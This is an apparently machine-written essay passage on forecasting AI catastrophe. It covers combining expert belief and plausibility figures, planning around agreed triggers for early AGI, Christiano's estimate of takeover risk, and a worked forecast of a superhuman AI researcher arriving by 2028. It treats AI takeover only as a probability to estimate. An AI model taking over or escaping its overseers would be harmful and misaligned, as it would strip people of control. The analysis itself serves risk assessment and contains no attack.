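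Lohn shows that two groups could agree about the strength of the case for extinction even if their probabilities of extinction differ 250-fold. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005. The concerned group would see almost no evidence against extinction, which gives a probability of 25%, while the sceptical group would have a certainty of about 0.5 that extinction won't happen, which gives 0.1%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody has asked these groups for the extra numbers, so this is only a possibility.

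The results depend heavily on what experts mean by the part they leave unstated. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, using Dempster's rule | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, using Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

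Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, so that their agreement is not counted twice. He concedes that the rules can give strange results, that experts have more practice with probabilities, and that the new numbers may be less accurate. He mainly aims to communicate uncertainty better.

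### Planning without agreed odds

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could prepare for an early AGI in the same way. Governments should also decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Different policies can wait for different evidence. Help for displaced workers could follow measured job losses, while security measures would have to respond to AI capabilities.

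RAND discloses that language models wrote the main draft of its review, and that researchers directed, checked and revised it. Language models tend to repeat published opinion about AI risk, as Kauk found, so the review should not count as another independent source on dates. Its advice to agree on triggers in advance is good on its merits, but "substantially automating" needs an exact definition, for the same reasons a checkpoint does.

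Planning this way still requires probabilities. No government can prepare for every scenario, and planners ignore alien invasion because they think it is very unlikely. Triggers require probabilities too, because a trigger can fire when no takeoff is coming. Whether it justifies emergency measures depends on how likely a takeoff is once the trigger fires and on the measures' downsides. A stricter trigger would cause fewer false alarms but might fire too late.

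Belief and Plausibility also don't tell a minister what to do when her decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%. With a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, the risk could be above or below that threshold. A single probability would tell her whether to adopt the measure, and forecasters can show how uncertain they are by adding how far they expect their estimate to move. A forecast such as "50%, but one more good study could take me to 30% or 70%" conveys much of what Lohn wants, and people can score it later.

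Numbers also help listeners check whether an argument is consistent. Christiano said that there is no quantitative model or reference class for an AI takeover, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion, but his own numbers can still be checked against each other. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and a takeover would then have a 50% chance, the risk for that year is about 17%. This agrees with his remark that the risk would be well above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down.

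### A tested forecast, written out

A forecaster who accepted the invented probabilities in the three-model table could publish the statement below, which assumes that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 under the accelerating loop, 30% under the lasting boost and 5% under little effect.

> As of 1 December 2026, there is a 33% chance that some company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher, as the AI Futures Project defines it, by the end of 2028, provided that no pause of more than three months affects the developers of the three best models. Such a pause has a 30% chance and would lower the figure to 10%, so the overall probability is 26%. The forecast gives 29% to an accelerating loop, 47% to a lasting boost and 24% to little effect. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and the forecast includes a 30% chance that this measurement is unsound. Anthropic's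 staff surveys and automation index are not counted as separate evidence. Slow growth on real tasks at OpenAI is some evidence against the accelerating loop. Two tests were inconclusive. In hindcasts, curves with a change of pace beat a single straight line on three measures out of four, but did not show whether progress will keep accelerating, and estimates of the returns parameter r fall on both sides of 1. Nobody can yet test whether research done by AI follows the same equation as research done by people, or whether the loop would continue after people left it. The next revision will follow a repeat of METR's study, due by November 2027. A pace more than three times the old one has a 50% chance under the accelerating loop, 15% under the lasting boost and 5% under little effect. That result would raise the probability of the accelerating loop from 29% to 64%, and any slower pace would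 lower it to 19%.
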